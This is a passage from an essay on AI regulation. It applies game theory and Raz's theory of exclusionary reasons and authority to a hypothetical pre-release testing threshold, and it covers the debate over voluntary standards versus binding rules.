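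Several leading developers asked for binding rules in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. OpenAI wrote in *AI policy window* that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked for mandatory national regulation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers are in an intense race. He proposed common tests from a new standards body, voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States.

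These developers want compulsory rules, which is weak evidence that they face a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game. In an assurance game, they could have asked only for better information about one another. The evidence is weak because penalties would help in an assurance game too, by reassuring a nervous developer that the others will comply.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' positions and finds that Meta, unlike the others, rejects the premise of pre-release review. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead, although he would give the government access to partly trained models. If Meta thinks it would be worse off with everyone delaying than with nobody delaying, it is in none of the three situations. Rule T would then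 burden Meta for the sake of other people, and a regulator would have to justify it on that basis.

Companies might also want common rules for competitive reasons. A developer that already runs an expensive test loses little when the law requires it, while a rival that doesn't may have to delay its next model. When Amodei published his proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports a different accusation from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who argued that Anthropic does not really want a pause and is using the idea to promote its expected stock-market listing.

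Amodei answered the charge about dominance by saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he also noted that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain size. These exemptions are good evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to keep out start-ups, but weaker evidence that it isn't trying to slow down rivals of its own size, since those rivals would not be exempt.

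A wish for predictability could also explain some of the requests. In July 2026, Eastland and Cook reported that AI executives had complained about ad hoc federal interventions. US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Companies in this position might welcome a fixed procedure even if they did not fear being undercut.

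Self-interest does not rule out a common problem, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule that binds everyone raises a purely selfish developer's payoff from 1 to 3, and a rule that binds only its rival raises it to 4. A company's support for a rule is therefore more informative when the rule would burden the company itself. A company that asks only for tests it already passes has not shown that it is trying to escape a race. If Anthropic campaigned for a security standard that it could not yet meet, and accepted that its own models would have to wait, competitive advantage would be a much less plausible explanation.

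### Can voluntary standards do the work?

Some scholars think private bodies could solve most of these problems without binding rules. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2025) defends voluntary consensus standards as a second-best solution. It compares them with regulation as it operates in practice, since no available system is ideal.

Much of their case rests on competition between standards. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because its range and speed were better. Had a regulator mandated Bluetooth, developers would have been stuck with it until the regulator changed its mind. Governments have also backed bad standards, as the US government did with the Clipper Chip, a device that would have given law enforcement access to encrypted messages. It abandoned the chip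 within a few years, after a researcher exposed serious flaws and few people adopted it. Standards bodies face competition too. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other browser developers grew impatient with the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

The argument for leaving standards to competition is strong for formats. Mueller and Yoo suggest standard formats for disclosing information about models and a standard protocol for reporting flaws. Companies that want to read one another's reports would have reason to adopt these without being forced. But until one standard wins, developers may use incompatible ones. A regulator could settle on one sooner, at the risk of choosing the worse format.

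Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards impose costs on a company without immediately benefiting it, and ask whether firms would adopt these voluntarily. Part of their answer is that careless companies already face lawsuits and public anger. A developer that ignored a widely accepted standard could find it harder to defend itself in court. In the prisoner's dilemma, these pressures would be enough if the expected loss from being sued or shamed were above 1. The loss might well be lower, since a victim of a biological attack would struggle to prove which model had helped the attacker.

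They put more weight on the threat of regulation, which they consider one of the strongest reasons for companies to adopt demanding standards. But new regulation would fall on careful companies too. Suppose the government will impose rules that cost each developer 2 if either of them skips. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

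If B tests, A now prefers to test, because skipping would trigger the regulation and leave A with 2 instead of 3. If B skips, the regulation will come whatever A does, and A still does better by skipping. The threat has improved the situation by turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a standards body could assure each company that the other is testing by publishing reliable test results. But this works without a binding rule only as long as companies believe the government is able and willing to impose one.

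A private body could try to impose the penalty itself, for example by having its members sign contracts to pause when a model fails a test. Felstead explains that this could violate US antitrust law, because the members would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make the agreement effective would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The companies seem to disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies did not need one to work together.

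A voluntary body also cannot bind a company that does not want to join. Mueller and Yoo note that "consensus" in standards work does not require unanimity, only the absence of sustained opposition from any important group. Meta is important enough that it could block consensus on a strict release test, and it could also decline to adopt the test. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the AI companies had not reached consensus on what the standards should be, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and that the government should set mandatory standards instead.

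Even full agreement among developers would not explain why Rule T sets the threshold at 60. Suppose A and B both want a common threshold, and each gets 2 if they settle on 60 and 3 if they settle on 75, because the higher threshold would delay fewer releases. They would quickly agree on 75, and neither would have any reason to cheat. This would solve their coordination problem but expose the public to unfiltered models scoring between 60 and 75, because the developers' payoffs do not include the public's losses.

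Mueller and Yoo accept that technical standards can contain value judgments, such as how much risk of discrimination is acceptable, and they want civil society groups to help write the standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that the industry-led model has the right incentives, understanding or legitimacy for such judgments, although it works well for simple technical matters. Adding public representatives would bring the losses that had been left out into the discussion. The disagreement would still not be a technical one, and someone would still need the right to choose between 60 and 75 if the discussion ended without agreement.

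## What does it mean for a rule to replace a developer's own judgement?

A developer whose new model scores 63 may be convinced, after months of study, that the model is harmless. If Rule T has exclusionary authority, that conviction no longer counts as a reason to release it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of how a rule could have this effect. In *The Problem of Authority*, he described his subject as how subjecting one's will to another's might be justified.

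### Reasons about reasons

When reasons conflict, people ordinarily weigh them and do whatever has the most support overall, as Perry describes in *Second-Order Reasons?*. A developer might weigh the revenue from a release against the risk of misuse. Raz called such considerations first-order reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some other reason. Raz was mainly interested in exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act for certain other reasons.

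*The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma, 2024) quotes at length one of his examples, about a woman called Ann. A friend offers her a complicated investment, and the offer expires at midnight. Ann has had a long and upsetting day and does not trust her own judgement. Her friend points out that refusing to consider the offer amounts to rejecting it. Ann agrees and rejects the offer, although she has not concluded that it is a bad one. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her opinion of the investment, without making the investment any worse.

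In another of Raz's examples, an officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong arguments for disobeying, and Jeremy replies that the friend may be right but that the decision is not his own to make. The order gives Jeremy a reason to take the van and a reason not to act on some of the reasons against taking it. Raz called this pair a protected reason. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999), first published in 1975, he argued that rules have the same structure, and he also used exclusionary reasons to explain promises and decisions.

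According to Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* (2023), Raz thought that a threat, by contrast, gives a person a new reason to comply but leaves them free to weigh the pros and cons. If Rule T were only a threat of a fine, a developer would do no wrong by deciding that the fine was worth paying.

The excluded reasons still exist. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) discusses a parent who has promised to choose a school based only on the child's interests. The best school is distant and expensive. The parent should not reject it because of the fees, but the fees are still a burden, and the parent would have been lucky if the best school had been the cheap one nearby. Similarly, if a developer has to delay a harmless model for three months to wait for a filter, the people who could have used the model lose something, even if the developer was right to wait.

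### From an arbitrator to a regulator

Raz modelled authority on an arbitrator, whom two people ask to decide between them when they cannot agree. "They ought to do as he says because he says so," Raz wrote, in a passage quoted in Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. The decision is also meant to replace the reasons it depends on. If the losing party weighed the decision against its original arguments, the dispute would probably continue.

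Raz generalised from this example in three theses, which Ehrenberg (2013) sets out in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*. According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A regulator should therefore choose the number in Rule T by considering factors such as the danger to the public, the benefits of the models and the harm from delay. These reasons can include things a developer does not care about. A developer indifferent to public safety would leave deaths out of its payoffs, but it would still have a reason not to help anyone cause them. On Raz's account, a regulator can therefore help a developer act on the reasons that apply to it by requiring something the developer does not want to do.

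According to the normal justification thesis, an authority is normally legitimate if people will act more closely in line with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement. An AI regulator might meet this condition because it knows more than developers, is less biased, or can get them to act alike. Raz added that the matter must not be one that it is better for people to decide for themselves, even at the risk of deciding wrongly. Choosing whom to marry is plausibly such a matter, but releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon is not.

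In *The Service Conception*, Kirby asks whether Raz also needed to require that people reliably believe the authority meets his other conditions. A regulator might set excellent thresholds but publish so little about how it chose them that no developer could tell they were excellent. It would then be hard to blame a developer for relying on its own tests. Stephen Darwall has separately questioned whether doing better by following someone's directives gives that person any standing to demand obedience.

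The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive should replace some of the reasons for and against an action rather than be added to them. Raz thought this follows from each of the other two theses. If the regulator has already weighed the dangers and benefits of models that score above 60, a developer that weighs them again alongside the rule counts them twice. And if the developer does better by following the regulator than by using its own judgement, it loses that advantage by using its own judgement to decide when to follow.

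To see how the advantage is lost, suppose developers believe that 20 models scoring above 60 are safe, but only five are safe and 15 are dangerous. Always following Rule T would delay the five safe models unnecessarily, while always following their own judgement would release the 15 dangerous ones. As a compromise, the developers might give the rule extra weight and release only the eight models they are most confident about. If three of these are safe and five are dangerous, the compromise avoids three unnecessary delays but releases five dangerous models, which is still much worse than following the rule every time. It would be better only if developers could tell in which cases their own judgement was more reliable than the regulator's.

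### What Rule T would exclude

An exclusionary reason limits which reasons people may act on but leaves them free to think about all of them. Raz remarked that someone in Ann's position could go through the arguments for amusement or as an exercise, provided she did not trust her judgement enough to act on it. A developer subject to a regulator's authority can likewise keep studying its model, publish evidence that a limit of 60 is too low, and lobby for 65. That evidence is a good reason to criticise the rule, but the developer may not treat it as a reason to release the model before the rule changes.

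A developer may also comply for any reason. Heuer points out that an exclusionary reason that protects a promise rules out certain motives for breaking the promise, but none for keeping it. Similarly, a developer that holds its model back only because it fears bad publicity has done all that the rule requires.

Exclusion also has a limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager who assigns an employee a task. The employee should not refuse because another task would be more efficient, but the manager's authority may not exclude the fact that the task is dangerous or immoral as a reason to refuse. For Raz, a directive displaces the reasons against it that the authority was meant to consider. The developer whose model scored 63 might have several reasons to release it anyway, and Rule T would not exclude all of them.

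The developer's own estimate that the model is safe is the clearest example of a reason the rule excludes, because the threshold was meant to settle how much danger is too much. But if the developer had evidence that its engineers had tested the wrong model, it would have reason to think the right one had not scored above 60, and it could run the test again without questioning the rule.

The rule excludes lost revenue from the developer's decision about whether to comply if the regulator was supposed to consider the cost of delay when it chose the threshold and the safeguards. If the legislature instead told the regulator to consider only safety, the legislature has already decided how much that cost should matter, and the developer has no better claim to reopen the question.

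The rule usually also excludes a rival's launch as a reason to release. If the rival's model passed with a score of 58, the regulator knew when it wrote the rule that some models would pass while others had to wait. If the rival's model failed with a score of 80 and the regulator did not punish its release, it is harder to say what the developer should do. If this happened often, the developer could reasonably doubt that it still did better by following the regulator. It would then be claiming that the regulator had lost its authority, and not merely that the rule left one reason for the developer to weigh.

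Finally, suppose that a new virus is spreading and hospitals could use the model to find treatments, so thousands of people would die if the developer waited three months for the filter. If nobody expected the regulator to consider such emergencies, Rule T does not exclude this reason for not waiting, so the developer has to weigh it against the rule, and it may outweigh the rule. Protected reasons are not always conclusive. In Heuer's example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch excludes the attractions of a neighbour's brunch, but an elderly relative's urgent need for help can still defeat it. If Rule T had included a procedure for emergency waivers, however, the regulator would have taken emergencies into account, and the developer should normally apply for a waiver instead of deciding for itself.

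### Is exclusion only a kind of weight?

Some critics doubt that exclusionary reasons are a distinct kind of reason. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* (Mian 2002) argues that examples of exclusion are extremely hard to find if the idea is taken in a strong sense, and that exclusion seems indistinguishable from weight in any weaker sense. Himma attributes a similar view to Perry, that Raz's exclusionary reasons are really first-order reasons that outweigh their competitors. On this view, Rule T gives developers a heavy reason to hold back a model that scores 63, and that reason usually outweighs the reasons to release it.

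The two accounts differ when some reasons against a rule fall within its scope and others do not. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model without safeguards has a danger of 25 and ordinary benefits of 20 on an invented scale. The regulator estimates both correctly, so Rule T rests on a margin of 5 against release. Developer A is too optimistic and puts the ordinary benefits at 40. Developer B estimates them correctly but faces an emergency that the regulator was not meant to consider, which adds 8 to the case for release. A should hold its model back, but B should release because the emergency outweighs the margin of 5.

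If Rule T were simply a weight to set against the benefits of release, it would have to be above 40 to stop A but below 28 to let B go ahead, which is impossible. (If the developers also count the danger of 25 separately, the limits become 15 and 3, which are still incompatible.) Suppose instead that both developers replace their own estimates of the danger and the ordinary benefits with the regulator's margin of 5. A then has nothing to set against that margin and correctly holds back, while B has 8 and correctly goes ahead.

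A critic could answer that developers should discount their own estimates wherever the regulator has already made a better one. This would give the right results, but a developer that discounts its estimate to nothing is doing what Raz recommended. Mian's dilemma works better against rules that exclude only part of a reason's force. If A should still act on its optimism when the benefits seem enormous, we can describe the situation at least as well in terms of weight as in terms of exclusion.

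Himma's 2024 argument is broader. Himma accepts that exclusionary reasons are a coherent idea but denies that anyone ever needs them to decide rationally what to do. Deciding whether to consider an offer is itself an act, with ordinary reasons for and against it, so Ann can decline because considering a complicated contract while exhausted is a bad idea. Jeremy can treat his order as a strong reason that only something like gross injustice could outweigh. Himma adds that people reasoned about orders and promises long before Raz invented the concept, apparently without needing it.

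This seems right about Ann, whose case involves no authority, but it is less convincing about regulators. Raz's examples may not prove that people must reason as he describes, but the arguments about double counting and about the developers' 20 models give them a reason to do so where the normal justification thesis is met. Developer A could describe its decision in Himma's terms, as a first-order decision about whether to rely on its own estimate. It would still not act on that estimate, and Rule T would still have replaced its judgement in the sense that matters to a regulator.

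According to Himma's summary, Noam Gur accepts the concept but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. The regulator might have made a terrible mistake, and it seems wrong to ignore very strong reasons merely because the regulator was supposed to have considered them. The limited scope of exclusion partly answers this objection. A defender of Raz could also exempt obvious errors. If a misprint in the official text turned the 60 into a 6, a developer could recognise the mistake without redoing the regulator's risk assessment. But some large errors are not obvious, and a developer that discovers one may have to wait for the regulator to agree. Anyone who accepts pre-emption has to accept some cases like this to avoid the larger number in which developers wrongly believe they have found such an error.

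### Does it matter why a developer breaks the rule?

Raz defined exclusion in terms of motives, and this has drawn separate objections. Daniel Whiting rejects all second-order reasons, arguing, in Himma's summary, that people cannot choose which reasons they act on. But some laws seem to require such a choice. Moore mentions employers who may dismiss a worker for no reason but not to punish whistleblowing. An employer can obey such a law, and a developer could similarly adopt a release procedure that does not accept sales forecasts as grounds for an exception. Heuer adds that Whiting relies on the claim that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Raz did not need this claim, since an exclusionary reason rules out certain motives without requiring any particular one.

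Moore regards laws about retaliation as rare exceptions, because lawmakers and commanders usually care whether people do as they are told, not why. Heuer's asymmetry answers part of this objection, because it allows developers to comply from any motive. But suppose two developers release similar models during the same epidemic, one to save lives and the other to make money. On Raz's account, only the second has acted for an excluded reason. A regulator would probably excuse both or neither, depending on whether the emergency was serious enough to justify a release.

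According to Moore, most people who think that a rule excludes reasons mean that those reasons no longer count towards whether an action is right, rather than something about motives. Moore calls this the justificatory sense of exclusion. He thinks this common opinion is mistaken because valid reasons always count, even when a moral rule nearly always outweighs them. Raz himself suggested an image for Moore's view while they were teaching a seminar together. Someone standing in front of a dam sees the water only once it spills over the top, but all the water behind the dam raises the water level. In the same way, each benefit of releasing a model would add to the case for breaking Rule T, even if the total hardly ever became large enough to justify doing so.

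Raz and Heuer also denied that a rule can cancel a good reason, so anyone who adopts the justificatory sense must explain how a reason can remain good but be excluded as a justification. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* adopts this sense, rejecting Raz's account based on motives in favour of one based on the role that reasons play in justification. One possible explanation is that the reason keeps its force but bears on the regulator's decision about the rule, not on the developer's decision about whether to follow it. For example, lost revenue can be a good reason for the regulator to raise the threshold to 65 without being an acceptable justification for releasing a model while the threshold is 60. This version fits AI rules better than Raz's because a regulator can assess a company's justifications much more easily than its motives.

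In his last paper on the subject, which Moore quotes, Raz chose to "remain non-committal" about whether exclusionary reasons, his original explanation of pre-emption, were the best one. The idea that a directive can replace some competing reasons does not depend on his theory of motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Gur, David Enoch and Frederick Schauer on other ways to understand the idea.

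### Where the new reason comes from

Other critics object that rules do not create reasons in the way Raz supposed. In Himma's summary, Enoch argues that a directive triggers reasons people already had by changing the facts. For example, a developer already has a reason to report incidents in whatever form the regulator's staff can process. When the regulator announces Rule F, it determines which form that is, and the developer's existing reason now applies to that form.

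Raz could accept much of this, because his dependence thesis also ties directives to reasons people already have. Triggering explains how a developer gets a reason to use the form, but not whether that reason is added to the developer's other reasons or replaces some of them. A developer might already have had a general reason to let a competent regulator's decisions replace its own, and an announcement could trigger that reason too.

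George Klosko, Jonathan Wolff and Chaim Gans hold that people often ought to obey the law, for reasons such as fairness and the common good, but never have to defer to it. Fives (2023), in *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority*, calls them pluralists and defends authority against them. Klosko argues that theft is wrong whether or not it is illegal, so treating its illegality as a further moral reason against it counts the same reason twice. Raz had used the danger of double counting to argue that directives must replace other reasons, but the pluralists conclude from it that directives give no separate moral reason at all.

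Fives replies that the law often settles what morality leaves open. People have a moral reason not to drive dangerously, but this gives them no reason to keep to exactly 50 miles per hour until a legitimate authority sets that limit.

The speed limit is good evidence that a law can give people a new, content-independent reason. It is weaker evidence for exclusion, since a driver could accept the new reason and still weigh it against being late for a meeting. Fives also uses Raz's example of a red traffic light, which would stop working as a law if all drivers decided for themselves whether it was safer to go through. Fives acknowledges the critics' reply that people can treat such rules as if they were authoritative for as long as they have good enough reasons to. Fives's stronger point is that the pluralists want to distinguish what a legitimate law demands from what merely has the most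 reasons in its favour. This is difficult without something like exclusion, and Fives thinks that Gans in effect accepts it.

### What officials need to claim

Raz believed that every legal system claims authority of this kind for its laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought states claim to pre-empt all their citizens' competing reasons unless the law explicitly provides otherwise. This would make Rule T extremely demanding. Few AI regulators could plausibly have the authority to exclude a reason they had never been asked to consider.

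Ehrenberg accepts that people who accept a law's authority treat it as pre-emptive, but denies that law has to claim to be pre-emptive. Someone who claims that a glass contains water is not claiming that it contains hydrogen and oxygen, even though water consists of them. Similarly, officials can claim a right to control what developers do without claiming anything about how developers should reason. Mian also thinks it unlikely and unnecessary that all legal authorities frame their claims in terms of exclusionary reasons.

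Ehrenberg's evidence includes the defence of necessity in criminal law, which allows defendants to argue that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. If breaking Rule T were a crime, a developer might use this defence after releasing its model during an epidemic. A court that accepted the defence would let the developer's own reasons prevail over the rule, possibly including reasons that the legislature had considered and rejected. Raz's defenders could answer that the defence is an exception written into the law, which limits what each rule excludes. This answer works well for exceptions that lawmakers have defined in advance, but less well for the novel claims of necessity that Ehrenberg stresses.

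If Ehrenberg is right, the wording of a standard does not determine whether it has exclusionary authority. A developer might have good reason to let Rule T replace its own judgement even if the regulator issued the rule as a simple command. A regulator could also claim, mistakenly, that its threshold overrides all other considerations.

### If rules only add weight

Even if the critics are right that no rule can exclude a reason, a regulator could still give developers content-independent reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists, including Scott Shapiro and Allen Buchanan, regard authoritative directives as especially forceful reasons of this kind. On their view, the duty to follow Rule T would usually outweigh any opposing reasons.

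This would make little difference in ordinary commercial cases. Himma argues that moral reasons defeat prudential ones, such as the prospect of making money, even without exclusion. If so, a developer that released its model at 63 to protect its revenue would be acting wrongly on either account.

The accounts have different implications when a developer has moral reasons of its own. Suppose it sincerely believes that its model will help doctors save far more lives than will be lost through misuse, and that the regulator considered this benefit but underestimated it. If Rule T only adds weight, the developer may release the model once it expects enough good to come of it, and it must judge for itself how much is enough. If the regulator has exclusionary authority, the developer should present its evidence to the regulator and withhold the model until the filter is ready or the threshold changes.

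## Does a coordinating role give a regulator exclusionary authority?

Someone who thinks an AI regulator has exclusionary authority might argue from the trouble that developers have acting alike without one:

1. Developers have good reason to act alike on certain matters, such as how they report incidents and when they hold back a model.
2. They can do this only if a regulator settles what they will all do.
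3. So each developer has a duty to follow the rule that the regulator makes.
4. So the rule replaces the developer's own judgement about what to do.

The coordination argument is attractive because it doesn't require the regulator to be wise or elected. Even if the regulator chose the order of Rule F's fields by drawing lots, developers would still have one order to use. But a developer can have reason to do what other developers do without owing the regulator obedience. It can also have a duty to follow a rule and still weigh that duty against other reasons.

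### Disagreement about the scheme

In *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, the legal philosopher John Finnis (1985) considers games like the one with Formats X and Y too simple to explain law. Once the players have identified a solution, none of them has any reason to deviate from it, so they don't need a duty to follow it. In real disputes, some people would rather have no scheme at all than the one their government chose. Meta may prefer no scheme to Rule T.

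Finnis therefore uses "coordination problem" more broadly. In his sense, people have one whenever acting together would bring many of them large benefits they could not otherwise get in practice, enough of them share an interest in some such scheme, and the difficulty is selecting one they will follow. Rule T could fit this definition even if Meta would prefer no rule. But the first step of the argument then includes a moral judgement, because someone has to decide that the benefits are worth the burden on those who do not want the scheme. *A Taxonomy of Legal Control* (2018) gives the example of a law that makes everyone attend a rain dance because the majority wants one. If Finnis rejects this law as unreasonable, it is unclear whether he thinks there was never a coordination problem or that there was one that has to remain unsolved.

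Finnis thinks people can coordinate only through unanimity or authority. He imagines a community with four possible schemes for a river. It could keep the water pure, let everyone use the river as a free sewer, allow unlimited dumping for a fee, or allow limited dumping under supervision. If a quarter of the population favours each scheme and complies only with that one, no scheme will bring significant benefits. People who disagree must therefore agree to go along with whichever scheme a recognised procedure selects.

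This claim is too strong for formats. The residents of Oberlin needed no vote or official to settle who should ring back after a dropped call. The claim is more plausible for Rule T, because developers that disagree over whether the threshold should be 50, 60 or 75 could wait a long time for a convention to emerge, and those that favour the highest threshold would lose little by waiting.

A regulator can also help developers notice that they have a common problem. Donald Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*, credits Raz with this point. In game theory, people are in a coordination problem only if each understands the situation, wants to coordinate and knows that the others do too. Recognising the problem is therefore itself a coordination problem. Five developers might all want a common incident form while each believes that the other four are happy with their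 own. A regulator that publicly proposed a form would show all five that the question was open. This is useful, but a trade journal could do the same by publishing a survey, and nobody would think that this gave the journal the right to give orders.

### The farmer and the river

Raz and Finnis disagreed about whether the need for a common scheme gives people a duty to obey the law that sets it up. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz accepted that everyone has a moral reason to help keep rivers clean, and that a law can help by stating publicly what each person has to do. But he thought the reason to cooperate came "entirely from the factual existence of the social practice of cooperation" (quoted by Finnis). It made no difference to Raz whether the practice came from a law, a campaign by enthusiasts or spontaneous habit.

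Finnis replied with the example of a farmer beside the river who thinks that cleaning it up is bad policy, because it will cost him money and burden exporters whose foreign competitors have no such rules. Neither a campaign against pollution nor a growing habit among his neighbours gives him sufficient reason to stop polluting, since he thinks they are misguided. Once a law passes, however, he can reason that the legal system also protects his farm, enforces his contracts and supports the price of his produce. He expects the losers to obey when his side wins a vote, so it is only fair that he should obey when he loses. Finnis calls the law a seamless web because its subjects may not pick and choose among its requirements. In later work he added that law lets people coordinate for the common good without drafting them into a single national enterprise.

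A developer that thinks Rule T is foolish could reason like the farmer. It relies on the courts to enforce its contracts with data centres and to punish anyone who steals its model weights. If it wants its rivals to respect those laws when they are inconvenient, it has some reason to respect Rule T. But this reason comes from fairness within the legal system as a whole, and it would also apply to a law that didn't coordinate anyone's behaviour. Finnis may have shown that the farmer should obey, but the farmer's reasoning hardly depends on the need for people living beside rivers to coordinate.

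Replying in the same journal issue, Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, objected that even if the law does not permit people to pick and choose which laws to follow, this does not show that they may not do so, unless they already have a duty to obey it. He also doubted that fairness requires people to contribute in return for benefits they had no choice about receiving. Even where people should contribute their share, he thought breaking a law could not be unfair if it harmed no one and did not interfere with any public good.

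The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry about unrequested benefits with Robert Nozick's example of neighbours who take turns entertaining their community over a loudspeaker. A resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts without asking for them does not seem to owe a turn. Defenders of the fairness argument reply that some benefits are so indispensable that anyone who receives them owes a share. Protection from biological attack is plausibly one of these, while an orderly archive of incident reports probably is not. Even then, a fair share may differ from what the law requires. A developer that left out Rule T's filter but spent twice as much on vaccine stockpiles would break the rule but would hardly be a free-rider.

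Raz accepted that a law can create a duty by coordinating people. He imagined countryside that visitors have spoiled with so many barbecues that one more makes no difference. The government then bans barbecues except in a few places. Raz argued that he now has a duty to obey because the ban might reverse the damage, and he attributed this duty to the law's authority, since the law "can best arrange matters". He and Finnis agreed that a coordinating law can bind, but disagreed about how far the duty extends.

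Raz tested this by imagining the river ten years later. The farmer has reason to conform if the scheme has become the general practice, but if everyone has forgotten it, conforming serves no useful purpose, except perhaps to avoid a penalty or a misunderstanding. The law is the same in both cases, so Raz concluded that the reason to conform comes from the practice.

This argument is good for a scheme that has had time to succeed or fail, but less convincing for the beginning, when there is no practice yet. On the day Rule F takes effect, no developer has filed a report on the official form, and the rule itself is each developer's best evidence that the others will soon file. Even then, the rule matters because of what it leads developers to do.

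### What kind of reason is this?

Regan distinguishes facts that are reasons in themselves from facts that only indicate what other reasons there are. When an indicator is unusually reliable, people may do best to follow it without checking the underlying facts each time. Regan calls this following an indicator-rule. For example, if a regulator's list of dangerous models were almost never wrong, a developer might sensibly consult the list and ignore its own impressions. An indicator-rule can exclude other reasons, but only because of what it is evidence for.

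A coordinating directive is more than an indicator, because it changes the facts by making one option salient. Regan argues that the directive still gets its importance from this effect. In Regan's view, Raz came close to admitting this in 1989 when he said that people may ignore a coordinating practice that a government tries but fails to establish. If the directive were a reason in itself, it would remain one after the practice failed.

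*A Taxonomy of Legal Control* treats coordination as a different kind of control from authority. It describes three main ways the law gets people to comply. The law can threaten or reward them, exercise authority over them, or change their situation by changing what other people do. Suppose developer A prefers Format Y, but the regulator names Format X and A switches because it expects developer B to switch. A still thinks Y is better, but it judges switching to be best overall, so it has not deferred to anyone.

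According to *A Taxonomy of Legal Control*, someone who benefits from others' compliance and does not want to free-ride may follow a rule they consider inefficient, but they will presumably stop once the burden is too far out of proportion to the benefit. A developer might fill in a clumsy form that takes two hours, but not one that takes its whole safety team a month. Someone who would follow even a pointless rule merely because others were going to would be treating the rule as authoritative.

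If a person should comply with a directive because complying contributes to an important collective effort, that seems to be an ordinary reason, which competes with opposing reasons but does not replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Raz and the legal philosopher Leslie Green both drew this conclusion in 1989. Green (1990), in *The Authority of the State*, argues that only the consent of the governed could justify the authority that states claim. He nevertheless defends civility, a willingness to tolerate some imperfection in institutions. A civil developer could accept a regulator's clumsy form without believing that the regulator had the right to impose it. Philosophers now call the view that directives only add reasons the additive account, and *Exclusionary power of political directives* lists Moore among its defenders.

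Raz also thought that a coordinating law can have authority and that authority pre-empts. This is consistent with his view here if pre-emption requires more than a coordinating role. Under the normal justification thesis, it requires that developers do better by treating the rule as settled than by deciding for themselves. Contributing to a common scheme gives them an ordinary reason to comply. The rule replaces their judgement only if they would coordinate worse by continuing to weigh that reason against others.

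### If every developer reopens the question

There is a strong case that developers would coordinate worse if they weighed a rule alongside their own opinions. Suppose two developers think that Rule T's threshold should be 50, two think it should be 75, and one doubts that testing before release prevents anything. The regulator chooses 60. If each developer weighs that rule alongside its own opinions, none can predict what the others will do without knowing how they see the risks, which is what they disagree about. To coordinate, each needs to know that the others will not act on their own opinions of the threshold. Finnis similarly says that people must keep treating the choice of a scheme as having settled the question long after it was made.

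A defender of ordinary weighing can reply that reliance is valuable and that developers should count it. Suppose releasing a model that scored 63 would benefit a developer by 6 but harm everyone else by 20, because the breach would make them doubt the scheme. The developer can compare 6 with 20 and hold the model back without excluding any reason from consideration. If an emergency made the release worth 50, the developer should go ahead despite the lost trust. Others can still rely on a developer that reasons this way, just as people rely on friends to keep appointments while knowing they would break one to take a child to hospital.

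The reply works as long as developers estimate the loss of trust correctly. But a company that wants to release a model is likely to think that its rivals will understand, or that they won't notice. If it puts the loss at 5 instead of 20, it will break the rule to gain 6. Its rivals face the same temptation, so they can foresee this and will trust it less from the start. They might all do better if each adopted a policy of not making this calculation for commercial releases.

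So reliance can be a first-order reason and still support exclusion. Ann's tiredness was also an ordinary fact, and it gave her a reason not to act on her opinion of the investment. But the defender of weighing is right that the case for exclusion now depends on evidence that developers misjudge the harm of departing from the standard. If they judged it accurately, they could coordinate just as well by weighing, and the regulator would have the same coordinating role.

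The exclusion would also be narrow. It would cover a developer's opinion that 75 is a better threshold than 60, because the regulator's choice was meant to end that dispute. Developers could still consider evidence that nobody is relying on the rule or that the scheme has collapsed, because the exclusion serves only to protect reliance. If all five developers had agreed to follow a private standards body, they would have the same reason to treat its threshold as settled, so the argument does not favour regulators in particular. Showing that a regulator has authority even over a developer that never accepted it requires a further argument.

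### When one developer is enough

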